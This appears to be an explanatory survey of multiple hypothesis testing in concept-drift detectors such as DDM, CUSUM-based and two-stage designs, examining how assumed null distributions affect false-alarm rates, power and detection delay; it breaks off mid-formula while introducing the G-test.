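# Multiple hypothesis tests for detecting concept drift and their sensitivity to assumed test-statistic distributions

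## What drift detectors test and how their errors are measured

Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of a model's inputs and the correct outputs. It can make a model trained on old data less accurate, so engineers often run a drift detector alongside the model. The detector repeatedly tests recent data and raises an alarm when something seems to have changed. Each test compares a number, called the test statistic, with a threshold. To choose the threshold, the designer has to know or assume how the statistic is distributed when there is no drift. If the assumption is wrong, the detector raises false alarms or misses real drift at rates the designer didn't intend.

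*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) tested one of the best-known detectors, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), on real data from the electricity market of New South Wales. The data comprised 45,312 half-hourly records from May 1996 to December 1998, a period in which the market expanded into adjacent regions. A decision tree (a classifier that sorts cases by a series of simple questions) predicted whether the price would move up or down relative to its average over the previous 24 hours. DDM monitors only the tree's mistakes, not the prices or demand figures. After each correct answer arrives, it updates the running error rate and compares it with the lowest level so far. A moderate rise triggers a warning, while a larger one counts as drift and causes a new tree to be trained only on the records since the warning.

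On the last day of data, the tree that DDM had refreshed was wrong 10.4% of the time, against 18.7% for a tree trained on the whole history. But Gama and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when this market drifted, or whether it did. The lower error rate is therefore evidence that discarding old records helped, but much weaker evidence that any particular alarm was right. They also ran DDM on census data from a single point in time, where there should be no drift, and it raised no alarm. That is encouraging, but one run without alarms is consistent with a wide range of false-alarm rates.

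### What counts as drift

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define drift as any moment t at which the joint probability P_t(X, y) differs from P_{t+1}(X, y), where X is the input and y is its correct label. The joint probability is the product of P(X), how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|X), how likely each label is for that input. Either factor can change without the other. A change in P(X) alone is usually called virtual drift, and a change in P(y|X) is real drift.

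Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give examples of virtual and real drift. When a weather model trained in autumn starts receiving winter data, the drift is virtual because the inputs are new but the same conditions still lead to the same weather. When a new strain appears, a model that predicts illness from symptoms faces real drift because the same symptoms now point to a different disease. Some authors use "concept drift" only for real drift, so it helps to check how each paper defines the term before comparing two papers.

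A stream of errors gives only indirect evidence of either kind of drift. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) stress in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that nobody can observe P(y|X) directly, so detectors have to rely on the classifier's errors. But those errors can also rise when only the inputs shift. The autumn weather model may well make more mistakes in January because it has seen few such days. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) ran standard error-based detectors on artificial streams in which only the inputs shifted, and they still raised alarms. A detector that compared only inputs missed every change in the labelling rule. Inputs can also shift without any rise in errors.

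A detector that monitors only a classifier's errors will miss drift that leaves the error rate unchanged. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, consider such cases very rare and not pressing, since the classifier still performs as well as before. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, disagree and consider the link between a model's errors and drift too loose to rely on. They have in mind factories and critical infrastructure, where the change itself may be the fault that an operator needs to find. The disagreement comes from what the detector is for, since monitoring errors is enough to decide when to retrain a model but not to find a failing sensor.

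### From a stream to a test

Lu and colleagues describe different drift detectors with one framework of four stages. A detector first retrieves data from the stream in blocks, because a single observation carries too little information about a distribution. It may then model the data, reducing them to the features that matter. Next, it computes a test statistic, which measures how far the new data differ from the old. Finally, a hypothesis test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. In DDM, the model is the classifier, the statistic is its running error rate, and the test compares that rate with the warning and drift levels.

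The blocks are called windows, and their layout varies between detectors. DDM uses a growing window, which Lu and colleagues call a landmark window. Its start stays fixed, and each new observation extends its end. Detectors that compare inputs tend to use two windows instead, a fixed reference window of older data and a test window of constant size that slides forward with the stream. Others slide both windows, or search for the best place to split one long window in two.

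The choice of window affects how quickly a change shows up. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 errors in its first 10,000 predictions, and its error rate then doubles to 20%. After another 100 predictions, the error rate over the whole growing window has risen only from 10% to 10.1%, while the rate over a sliding window of 100 would be about 20%. But a count over only 100 predictions varies a lot by chance, so detectors use a hypothesis test to judge whether a rise is more than chance variation.

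### A hypothesis test with small numbers

A detector can monitor the same classifier, whose long-run error rate is 10%, by counting the errors in each successive block of 100 predictions. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so the chance of an error is still 10%. The test statistic is the error count, which averages 10 without drift, though counts such as 8 or 13 are also common. The null distribution gives the probability of every possible count when there is no drift. If each prediction goes wrong independently of the others, this is the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. Under this distribution, the probability of 16 or more errors is 4.0%, and the probability of 19 or more is 0.46%.

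Suppose a window contains 17 errors. Its p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of a statistic at least as large as the one observed, is 2.1%. Whether that is small enough for an alarm depends on a threshold that the designer fixed beforehand. If the rule is to raise an alarm at 16 errors or more, this window triggers one.

This rule will sometimes signal drift when the distribution has not changed, which is a false alarm. The probability of a false alarm at one test, here 4.0%, is the false-alarm rate. Statisticians call the rate the designer intended the significance level. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) writes the false-alarm rate as Pr(S_t > θ | P_t = P_{t−1}), the probability that the statistic S_t exceeds the threshold θ given that the distribution is the same as at the previous time step.

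The rule will also miss some drifts. If the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, a window has 16 or more errors with probability 87%. This probability is the power of the test, and the other 13% is the chance of missing the drift in that window. Power depends on the size of the drift, and for a rise from 10% to 12% it is only 14%.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of p-values are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there was no drift, so a p-value of 2.1% does not mean there is a 2.1% chance that there was no drift, though this is the most common misreading.

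Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind it, not just the null hypothesis. Seventeen errors would be unusual if the error rate is still 10%, the errors are independent, and 10% was the right figure to begin with. A small p-value doesn't show which of these assumptions has failed. If errors tend to cluster, the count will vary more than the binomial allows, and windows with 17 errors may be common. The detector would then raise alarms far more than 4.0% of the time, even without drift.

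### Errors over a whole stream

A detector on a live stream runs its test hundreds or thousands of times, so the error rate of one test doesn't fully describe the detector's errors. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. With 20 separate windows and a 4.0% false-alarm rate for each, it is 56%.

Because a stream has no natural end, engineers often prefer the average run length, or ARL0, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when there is no drift. Ross and colleagues explain that without knowing the ARL0, we can't tell whether a detector's alarms are likely to be genuine. Suppose a detector raises 5 alarms in 500 observations. All five may be false if its ARL0 is about 100, but they are probably genuine if it is 5,000.

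Detection delay is the number of observations between a drift and the alarm for it. It pulls against the ARL0, as the running example makes plain if the alarm level goes up from 16 errors to 19. (The delays assume that the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% at the start of a window.)

| Alarm at | False-alarm rate per test | Power | Family-wise error rate, 20 windows | ARL0, in observations | Average delay, in observations |
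|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 errors or more | 4.0% | 87% | 56% | about 2,500 | about 115 |
| 19 errors or more | 0.46% | 64% | 9% | about 21,800 | about 157 |

False alarms become almost nine times rarer, while detection takes about 40 more observations, which is a good trade for a large drift. Halme and Koivunen (2026) present the theory behind this tradeoff in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. When observations are independent, no detector with an ARL0 of at least γ can bring its worst-case average delay below roughly log(γ)/I for large γ. Here I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an observation after the drift gives, on average, against the old distribution. The rough reasoning is that a detector adds up evidence until it reaches a threshold. After a drift, each observation contributes I on average, so the delay grows in proportion to the threshold.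 Without a drift, the evidence reaches the threshold only by chance, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the threshold rises.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, but the divisor I is very small for small drifts, so a strict threshold delays their detection the most. When the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, I is about 0.044, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 52 observations to the bound. When the error rate rises from 10% to 12%, I is about 0.002, and the same change adds about 1,100 observations.

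Late labels also add to the delay. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 observations, detection of real drift came 2,300 observations after the change instead of 1,300.

A detector's run length can vary greatly with the classifier that supplies its errors. Iovine and colleagues ran DDM on one artificial stream with three different classifiers. The average gap between false alarms was 238,456 observations with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, and 1,408 with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. Averages like these can rest on a handful of alarms, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is more than a hundredfold on the same data with the same detector. The classifier evidently helps shape the null distribution, so a threshold that suits one classifier may be badly wrong for another.

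The phrase "false alarm rate" has at least three meanings in this literature. Here it is the probability of a false alarm at one test. Iovine and colleagues use it for the share of alarms that are false, leaving out repeated alarms for the same drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the number of false alarms per unit of time. The three can differ greatly for the same detector. Take the rule that raises an alarm at 16 errors, and suppose 1 window in 100 contains drifted data with an error rate of 20%. Among 10,000 windows there will be about 395 false alarms and 87 true ones. The false alarm rate is then 4.0% by the first definition, 82% by the second, and 0.4 per thousand observations by the third.

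### Two meanings of "multiple hypothesis test"

In drift detection, the phrase "multiple hypothesis test" has a narrow and a wide sense. The narrow sense comes from Lu and colleagues, who divide detectors into those that monitor error rates, those that compare data distributions, and "multiple hypothesis test" detectors, which combine several tests, either in parallel or with one test confirming another. DDM uses a single statistic, so it is not in the third category.

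DDM performs multiple hypothesis testing in the wide sense, the usual one in statistics, because it repeats its test after every prediction. So does a monitor that checks many features at once. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) describes a typical arrangement with daily batches of data and 14 features over 30 days. One test per feature per day makes 420 tests. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, they would produce 21 false alarms on average without a correction for multiple testing.

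The problem of the assumed null distribution applies to both senses. Lu and colleagues' summary table lists how each detector carries out its hypothesis test. The most common entry in the narrow category is "distribution estimation", which means estimating how the statistic behaves without drift and setting the threshold from that estimate. Four of the ten detectors in that category have this entry, and three others use whatever methods their component detectors use. The label is loose, since one of the four is a three-layer detector whose thresholds, according to the same review, are preset at 0.5, a value its designers chose by experiment. That detector tests separately for changes in the labels, the inputs and the relation between them. Across all three categories, 13 of 29 detectors have the entry, including DDM.

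## Arranging several tests in parallel or in two stages

A detector that runs several tests needs a rule for combining their results into one decision. With the any-alarm rule, the detector reports drift as soon as any test raises an alarm. With a two-stage rule, it runs the second test only after the first raises an alarm, and reports drift only if the second does too.

Suppose tests A and B err independently, each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and they detect a certain drift with probabilities of 90% and 80%. Under the any-alarm rule, a window without drift raises no alarm only if both tests stay below their thresholds, which has probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so the false-alarm rate is 9.75%. The rule misses the drift only if both tests miss it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The two-stage rule requires both tests to raise an alarm, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.05 ×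 0.05 = 0.25% but also lowers the probability of detecting the drift to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 5% | 90% |
| Test B alone | 5% | 80% |
| Alarm if either test raises one | 9.75% | 98% |
| Alarm only if B confirms A | 0.25% | 72% |

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (Yu, Abraham and colleagues, 2017) gives the general formulas in terms of each test's false-alarm rate, α, and its probability of missing the drift, β. With K parallel tests, the any-alarm rule has a false-alarm rate of 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_K), which is close to the sum of the separate rates when they are small, and a miss probability of β₁β₂…β_K. The two-stage rule has a false-alarm rate of α₁α₂ and a miss probability of β₁ + (1 − β₁)β₂.

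All four formulas assume that the tests are independent. If they aren't independent, the two-stage false-alarm rate is the probability of a first alarm times the probability of a second alarm *given the first*, and that second factor can be far larger than α₂. If A and B were the same test on the same data, B would confirm every alarm and the combined rate would still be 5%. Yu and colleagues argue that their two stages are independent because they use very different statistics. That isn't quite enough, since different statistics computed from the same data can still rise together.

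The two-stage false-alarm rate can never exceed that of the first test, because every final alarm begins as a first-stage alarm. For the probability of missing a drift, Yu and colleagues give an upper limit of β₁ + max(1 − β₁, β₂), which is uninformative because it is always at least 1. A more useful upper limit is β₁ + β₂, where β₂ is the second test's miss probability over all drifts, whether or not the first test caught them. In the example, the two-stage power is therefore between 70% and 80%.

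### Parallel tests

An early parallel design is the test behind the Just-In-Time classifier. This classifier adds new labelled data while nothing changes and replaces its current setup when it detects drift (Alippi, Boracchi and Roveri, 2013, *Just-In-Time Classifiers for Recurrent Concepts*). The test comes from *Just-in-Time Adaptive Classifiers* (Alippi and Roveri, 2008), which built it on the older CUSUM (cumulative sum) method.

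CUSUM compares two distributions, φ₀ for the data before a drift and φ₁ for the data after it. For each observation x, it computes log(φ₁(x)/φ₀(x)), which is positive when x is more likely under φ₁, and adds the result to a running sum S. The sum tends to fall before a drift and climb after it. The test raises an alarm when S has risen more than a threshold h above its lowest value so far. This works very well if both distributions are known in advance, which is rare in practice.

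To get around this, Alippi and Roveri cut the stream into blocks and monitor block averages instead of single observations. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent observations are approximately normal, whatever distribution the observations have. The test therefore assumes a normal distribution and estimates its mean and variance from a training sequence without drift. For φ₁, it uses a normal distribution whose parameters lie at the edge of a confidence interval around the training estimates, to represent any state other than the old one. Alippi and Roveri say the test needs no assumptions about the process that generates the data, but it does need independent observations and blocks long enough for the averages to be close to normal.

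The threshold is the highest value that the statistic reaches in the training sequence. This rule is easy to automate, but it doesn't correspond to a chosen false-alarm rate. If the test restarts and runs on a drift-free stretch as long as the training sequence, it has roughly an even chance of raising a false alarm, because the two stretches are statistically alike and either could contain the higher maximum.

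For data with several dimensions, the test computes many features of each input, including its mean, its standard deviation and correlations between features. Principal component analysis, a standard way of condensing correlated variables, reduces them to a handful. There are then many ways in which the features might change, and each needs its own CUSUM test. Alippi and Roveri propose four sets of alternative hypotheses. (Lu and colleagues' review presents these as four choices of which features to monitor, but in the original the features are the same in all four.)

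| Configuration | Changes tested for | Tests with five features | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All features increase together | 1 | Misses many drifts |
| 2 | As 1, plus each case where all but one increase | 6 | None singled out; recommended as a compromise |
| 3 | One feature increases at a time | 5 | More false alarms |
| 4 | Every combination | 32 | Computing time grows exponentially |

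They compared the four configurations on six applications, including simulated gas sensors, X-ray photodiodes, recordings of people napping and a simulated chemical plant. Configuration 2 gave the best balance of false alarms and missed drifts. Configuration 3 detected drift fastest and missed the fewest drifts, but it raised more false alarms than the first two. The extra false alarms fit the any-alarm formula, since a chance fluctuation in any one feature can trigger an alarm.

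IV-Jac, the three-layer detector in Lu and colleagues' table, has one layer each for the labels, the inputs and the relation between them. It compares windows by their "weight of evidence", which measures how strongly a feature value points towards one label, and by "information value", which combines this over all the values of a feature. Separate layers can help an engineer see what kind of drift occurred. But their preset thresholds aren't tied to any false-alarm rate, so working out the combined rate requires first measuring each layer's rate.

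Ensembles run several complete drift detectors in parallel. One ensemble, e-Detector, first groups detectors that tend to find the same drifts and keeps the one with the lowest failure score in each group. It then reports drift as soon as any of the remaining detectors does. Dropping near-duplicates loses little power. But detectors that find different drifts probably also raise different false alarms, so their false-alarm rates add up almost in full. Five independent detectors with a false-alarm rate of 1% each have a combined rate of 4.9%.

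Yu and colleagues cite an experimental comparison in which ensembles did no better than single detectors. They argue that common detectors already catch most drifts and mainly suffer from false alarms, so an ensemble improves detection that was already good while adding more false alarms. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the intended false-alarm rate by the number of tests, can bring the combined rate back down, but it reduces the power of each test.

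### Confirming an alarm with a second test

In *Hierarchical Change-Detection Tests*, Alippi, Boracchi and Roveri (2017) set out a general two-stage design called HCDT. The first stage must need little computation, because it runs on every new observation, and must react quickly, because any delay there delays the whole detector. The second stage can be slow, since it runs only after an alarm, but it needs high power to avoid rejecting real detections.

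The procedure starts with a training sequence from a period without drift. If the raw data have trends or other structure, preprocessing turns them into values that are roughly independent and identically distributed, for instance by subtracting a model's predictions. The first-stage test then monitors these values until it raises an alarm.

At that point the detector builds a validation sequence by joining the original training data to a window of the most recent observations. The training data represent the old state, and the recent window should contain the new one if drift has occurred, so the detector doesn't have to store the whole stream in between. The second stage can estimate where the change happened, split the sequence there and test whether the two parts differ. Or it can try every possible split and adjust its threshold for the number of splits.

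If the second test finds no difference, the detector discards the alarm and restarts the first stage with its old settings. If it finds one, the data from the estimated change point up to the alarm become the new training sequence, and the detector reconfigures itself for the new state. If there are too few of these data, the detector collects more and checks them with the second-stage test before using them, since a drift still under way would spoil the new settings.

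The two tests also have to detect the same kinds of change. If the first responds to changes in the mean and the second only to changes in the variance, the second will reject genuine alarms. The second test is more powerful, but it can't replace the first because it is a one-shot test. Running it at every observation would produce far too many false alarms and require more computation.

Alippi and colleagues tested the design on 1,000 sequences of photodiode measurements from an industrial X-ray machine. Each sequence had 21,000 observations and six abrupt changes, one after every 3,000 observations. The first stage computed the mean and a transformed variance of successive blocks. It raised an alarm when no single value lay within the confidence intervals of the newest block and all the earlier ones. The transformation makes the variance approximately normal, so this detector also relies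 on an assumed distribution. The second stage used Hotelling's T-square test, which compares two sets of averages at once, at a significance level of 5%. For comparison, they ran the same detector with a second stage that confirmed every alarm.

| Average over the six changes | With validation | Every alarm confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| Missed changes | 0.27% | 0.22% |
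| Detection delay, in observations | 236.0 | 235.3 |

The false-positive rate here is the probability of a false alarm somewhere in a drift-free stretch, so it is closer to a family-wise error rate than to the false-alarm rate of one test. Validation cut it by about four fifths and added less than one observation of delay. However, the mean moved by between 1.4 and 2 standard deviations and the variance changed as well, so the changes were easy for the second test to confirm. With a smaller change, the second test would be more likely to reject a true alarm.

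Validation can never make detection faster if the first-stage settings stay the same, but it can do so indirectly by allowing a more sensitive first stage. In a simulation of 10,000 sequences whose mean rose by half a standard deviation, this approach sped up detection at the same false-positive rate for two first-stage tests that did not require the distributions to be known in advance.

### Retraining the classifier as a check

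HCDT monitors measurements, but it can also monitor a classifier's errors. Yu and colleagues adapted the two-stage idea to labelled streams in Hierarchical Linear Four Rates (HLFR). Its first stage, Linear Four Rates, tracks four measures of a classifier's accuracy in parallel and raises an alarm if any of them leaves its expected range. Yu and colleagues give the significance level for a single measure as the upper limit on the first stage's false-alarm probability, but by their own formula for the chance that at least one measure raises an alarm, that probability can reach nearly four times the stated limit.

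After a first alarm, the second stage takes the W labelled observations from before the alarm and waits for another W after it. It trains a new classifier on the earlier block and measures its error rate on the later one. It then pools all 2W observations and, 1,000 times, shuffles them, splits them into two halves, trains on one half and tests on the other. If nothing has changed, the order of the observations carries no information, so the error rate on the ordered split should be typical of those on the shuffled splits. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the classifier trained on the earlier block will have an unusually high error rate on the later one.

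The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled splits with an error rate at least as high as the ordered split's) / 1,001. If 19 of the 1,000 shuffled splits reach that error rate, the p-value is 20/1,001, or 2.0%, and the test confirms the drift at the 5% level. This level, η in the paper, applies to the p-value. Lu and colleagues' review instead describes η as a fixed threshold on the loss itself, but an error rate of 5% could be alarming for one classifier and excellent for another. Comparing the ordered split's error rate with those of shuffled splits adjusts for how hard the task is.

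On four benchmark streams with 100 runs each, HLFR raised fewer false alarms than its first stage alone. It found about as many of the true drifts on three streams and fewer on the fourth, Rotating Hyperplane, in which the boundary between classes moves. The two-stage formulas predict this pattern. HLFR's average delay was 482 observations on one stream, against 458 for the first stage alone, and the two delays were within 7 observations of each other on the other streams. But the published algorithm dates a confirmed drift to the first alarm. If the delays follow the same convention, they leave out the wait for W more labelled observations, and an operator would hear about the drift later than the reported delays.

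The check also takes a lot of computation, since each suspected drift requires training about a thousand classifiers, although they can be trained in parallel. η also needed tuning. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.01 for a stream of emails and 0.3 for a weather record so that all the detectors would raise similar numbers of alarms on real data. At 0.3, even a perfectly calibrated second test would confirm three in ten false alarms.

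### Asking for labels only after an alarm

HLFR needs the correct label for every observation, which may be slow or costly to obtain. In *Request-and-Reverify*, Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018) proposed two detectors whose first stage uses no labels. The detectors request labels for the second stage only after the first stage raises an alarm.

The first, HHT-CU, monitors the classifier's uncertainty by measuring the distance between its class probabilities and complete certainty. With two classes, complete certainty is (1, 0), so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a distance of about 0.14, while 0.6 and 0.4 give about 0.57. If the average distance rises by more than a bound set by Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent values within a fixed range, the detector requests labels for the N observations before the alarm and the N after it. The second stage runs HLFR's permutation test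 in both directions, training on the old block and testing on the new one, then the reverse. Either direction can confirm the drift, so this stage also follows an any-alarm rule, and its false-alarm rate can reach twice that of one direction.

The other detector, HHT-AG, compares the inputs themselves. It first compares each feature between a reference window and a test window using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If any feature differs, it requests the labels for both windows and applies a two-dimensional version of the test to the feature and label together.

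Yu and colleagues ran HHT-CU and HHT-AG on eight artificial streams and compared them with DDM, which needs every label, and with HHT-AG's first stage alone. They measured precision (the share of alarms that were true) and recall (the share of drifts detected), each averaged over a range of allowed delays. The table gives averages over the seven streams on which HHT-CU and HHT-AG detected anything.

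| Detector | Labels used | Precision score | Recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHT-CU | 27% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| HHT-AG | 55% | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| HHT-AG's first stage alone | 38% | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| DDM | 100% | 0.42 | 0.58 |

HHT-CU did better than DDM with about a quarter of the labels, but its advantage in recall disappears when the eighth stream, 4CR, is included. In 4CR, the relation between inputs and labels changes while the overall distribution of the inputs stays the same. Neither new detector raised an alarm on this stream, so neither requested any labels, while DDM scored 0.94 on both measures. The second test runs only after the first raises an alarm, so it can reject false alarms but cannot detect a drift that the first test missed.

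HHT-AG is less convincing. On two of the streams it used more than 96% of the labels, because every first-stage alarm, true or false, requires two windows of labels. On a real dataset of body postures, its first stage alone achieved the same precision, recall, delay and accuracy with fewer labels. On a real stream of news messages, HHT-CU found all the drifts with 31% of the labels and reached 85% accuracy, against 83% for DDM. On typing data it found only 14% of the drifts, though no detector in the comparison found more.

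### When both tests use the same data

HHT-AG's second test uses the same windows that triggered the first. If a feature differs between two windows by chance, the joint distribution of that feature and the label also differs, so the second test is likely to find the difference too. This may partly explain why the second stage improved precision so little.

Suppose the classifier from the first section, with its long-run error rate of 10%, is monitored by two tests in sequence. The first raises an alarm at 16 or more errors in 100 predictions, which happens 4.0% of the time without drift. The second confirms the alarm at 19 or more, which happens 0.46% of the time without drift. If the second test uses a fresh block of 100 predictions, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.04 × 0.0046, or about 0.018%. If it reuses the same block, it only sees blocks that already have at least 16 errors, and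 0.46/4.0, or about 11.5%, of those have at least 19. The second test then gives a false confirmation 25 times as often as its stated level, and the combined rate is 0.46%, the same as for the second test alone.

Alippi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in HCDT, whose validation sequence includes recent data that contributed to the alarm. They note that the second test's level no longer equals its actual false-alarm rate, though it remains useful for tuning. Their photodiode results give a rough idea of the gap, since validation reduced the false-positive rate from 11.8% to 2.4%, which means the second test confirmed about one false alarm in five. If its stated level of 5% had held, the final rate would have been about 0.6%.

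Their simulation contains a more extreme case. One version of HCDT used a first-stage CUSUM that knew both distributions exactly, and a second-stage z-test, which measures how many standard errors an average lies from its expected value. The z-test confirmed every alarm. Alippi and colleagues attribute this to the power of the CUSUM statistic, which left the z-test nothing to add. In fact the z-test had almost no way to disagree. The mean before the change was 1, the mean after it was 1.5, and the standard deviation was 1. Take the n observations since CUSUM's sum was last at its lowest, and let D be their total deviation from the old mean. With the lowest threshold in the experiment, 7, an alarm requires

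0.5D − 0.125n > 7, or D/√n > 14/√n + 0.25√n.

The left side of the second inequality is the z-value of those observations. The right side is smallest at n = 56, where it is 3.74, while the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level is only 1.64. So whenever CUSUM raises an alarm, a z-test on the same observations must confirm it, even if nothing has changed. By a standard approximation, this CUSUM has an ARL0 of about 15,600 observations, so around 85% of drift-free stretches of 30,000 observations would contain a false alarm.

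Statisticians call the general problem post-detection inference. *Valid Post-Detection Inference for Change Points Identified Using Trend Filtering* (2021) explains that a normal or t distribution is right for testing a change point fixed in advance. But if an algorithm found the change point in the same data, the test needs the distribution of its statistic conditional on that detection. This conditional distribution is harder to derive and depends on the algorithm. *TUNE* (2024) aims instead to control the family-wise error rate over all the detected changes, whichever algorithm found them.

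The same difficulty affects estimates of when the drift began, which HCDT uses to choose its new training data. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) proves that if the detector has a finite ARL0, no method can guarantee a confidence set with a 95% chance of including the true change point. Such a detector eventually raises an alarm even without a change, and then there is no true change point to include. A guarantee is possible only conditional on the alarm not being false.

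Fresh data are the simplest remedy. HLFR and HHT-CU use partly fresh data, because their second test compares a block from before the alarm with one collected afterwards. A completely fresh block helps fully only if it is independent of the old one, since a run of errors that continues past the alarm will mislead both tests. It also takes time to collect. Suppose the classifier's second test uses a new block of 100 predictions and both tests have their threshold at 16 errors. The combined false-alarm rate is 0.16%, and the power against a rise to 20% errors is 0.87 × 0.87, or 76%. A single test on all 200 predictions, with its threshold at 34 errors, has almost the same false-alarm rate and a power of about 88%. Splitting the data into two stages therefore wastes some of the evidence. It is worthwhile when labels for the second test are hard to obtain or the test takes a lot of computing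 time, since in this example it would run on only 4% of blocks without drift.

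## Setting an alarm threshold from an assumed distribution

Calculating a threshold's false-alarm rate requires the null distribution of the test statistic. A designer could measure that distribution by running the detector on data without drift, but measuring rare events takes a lot of data. If a detector should raise a false alarm in one window out of 1,000, observing ten takes about 10,000 windows, or a million predictions in windows of 100. Few teams have that many labelled predictions from a period they know was free of drift.

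Many designers therefore assume a distribution. A formula then gives the threshold immediately from one or two estimates, such as the classifier's usual error rate. This also takes very little computation, since the detector only updates a few numbers after each observation, whereas HLFR trains about a thousand classifiers for each suspected drift. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings*, propose a detector that assumes no particular distribution. They concede that model-based methods usually have more power and are easier to analyse when the model is correct, but object that these methods are vulnerable when the data don't match the model.

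### Normal and chi-square approximations

Designers most often assume that the test statistic is normally distributed, because of the central limit theorem. If n independent observations each have standard deviation σ, their average is approximately normal for large n, with standard deviation σ/√n. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.64 standard deviations with probability 5%, and by more than 3.09 with probability 0.1%. So the designer needs only a mean and a standard deviation to set a threshold for any false-alarm rate.

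The approximation is weakest in the tails, where thresholds lie. For the classifier with a 10% error rate, the normal approximation puts the probability of 16 or more errors in 100 predictions at 3.3%, while the exact probability is 4.0%. For 19 or more errors, it gives 0.23%, half the exact 0.46%.

If k independent variables each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum of their squares has a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. The distribution suits categorical data because each category's count is roughly normal and the test combines the changes in all the counts into a single measure.

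### The Drift Detection Method

DDM applies the normal approximation to a classifier's errors. After i predictions, it computes the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). This formula comes from the binomial distribution, so it assumes that errors are independent and that every prediction has the same chance of being wrong. Gama and colleagues rely on the normal approximation only after more than 30 predictions.

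DDM also needs a baseline error rate, but a classifier that is still learning has no fixed error rate, since its errors should keep becoming less frequent while the data distribution stays the same. DDM therefore stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3s_min. Gama and colleagues label these thresholds the 95% and 99% confidence levels.

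Suppose a classifier has made 80 errors in 400 predictions. Its running error rate p is 0.20, with a standard deviation s of √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02. If p + s, which is 0.22, is the lowest so far, the warning level is 0.24 and the drift level is 0.26. To reach the drift level at prediction 500, the classifier needs 121 errors in total, which gives p = 0.242 and s = 0.019. It would have to make 41 errors in the last 100 predictions, about twice the usual number.

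### Why three standard deviations don't mean 0.1%

DDM compares pᵢ + sᵢ with the drift level, so when sᵢ is close to s_min, the running error rate pᵢ only has to rise two standard deviations above its minimum to reach that level. A normal variable exceeds its mean by two standard deviations with probability 2.3%. The drift level's three standard deviations therefore don't imply a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, the probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by three.

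The minimum causes a bigger problem because DDM treats the best moment in the classifier's history, which may be partly luck, as the normal state. Suppose the true error rate is always 20% and DDM starts monitoring at prediction 31. With probability 3.7%, the classifier has made at most two errors by then. Two errors give p = 0.065, s = 0.044 and a drift level of 0.197, which is already below the true error rate. Later updates of the minimum can only lower the drift level, while the running error rate settles at 0.20, so a false alarm is certain eventually. This alone causes a false alarm in at least 3.7% of drift-free streams that run long enough.

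Each of DDM's repeated tests adds a further chance of a false alarm. Successive running error rates share nearly all their data, so a correction for repeated testing can't assume that the tests are independent.

At other moments the false-alarm rate is far below 0.1%. In the example with 400 predictions, if the true error rate is 20%, the probability of 41 or more errors in the next 100 is about one in a million. The drawback is slow detection, and *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) points out that this gets worse as DDM's window grows. If the error rate jumps from 20% to 30% after 400 predictions, DDM typically needs about 310 more to reach the drift level, compared with about 880 if the same jump comes after 10,000 predictions.

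Experiments confirm that false alarms are common. Oda found that DDM with default settings raised an alarm in 80% of drift-free runs, and no other setting in the experiment eliminated the false alarms. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) reports an average of 0.17 true negatives per drift-free stream for DDM, which suggests that 83% of the streams had at least one false alarm, close to Oda's result. The paper still praises DDM because its 2.7 false alarms per stream were the fewest of nine detectors.

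DDM also detected only 5.5% of the real drifts in the 2023 study. The paper's formula for the detectors' input assigns 1 to a correct prediction and 0 to an error. If the experiments followed that formula, DDM was testing for rises in accuracy, and neither of its figures would be good evidence of how it normally behaves.

### Chi-square thresholds for binned data

A detector that compares inputs can sort them into categories, or bins, and test whether the share in each has changed. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends the G-test for this. Its statistic is

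G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E),

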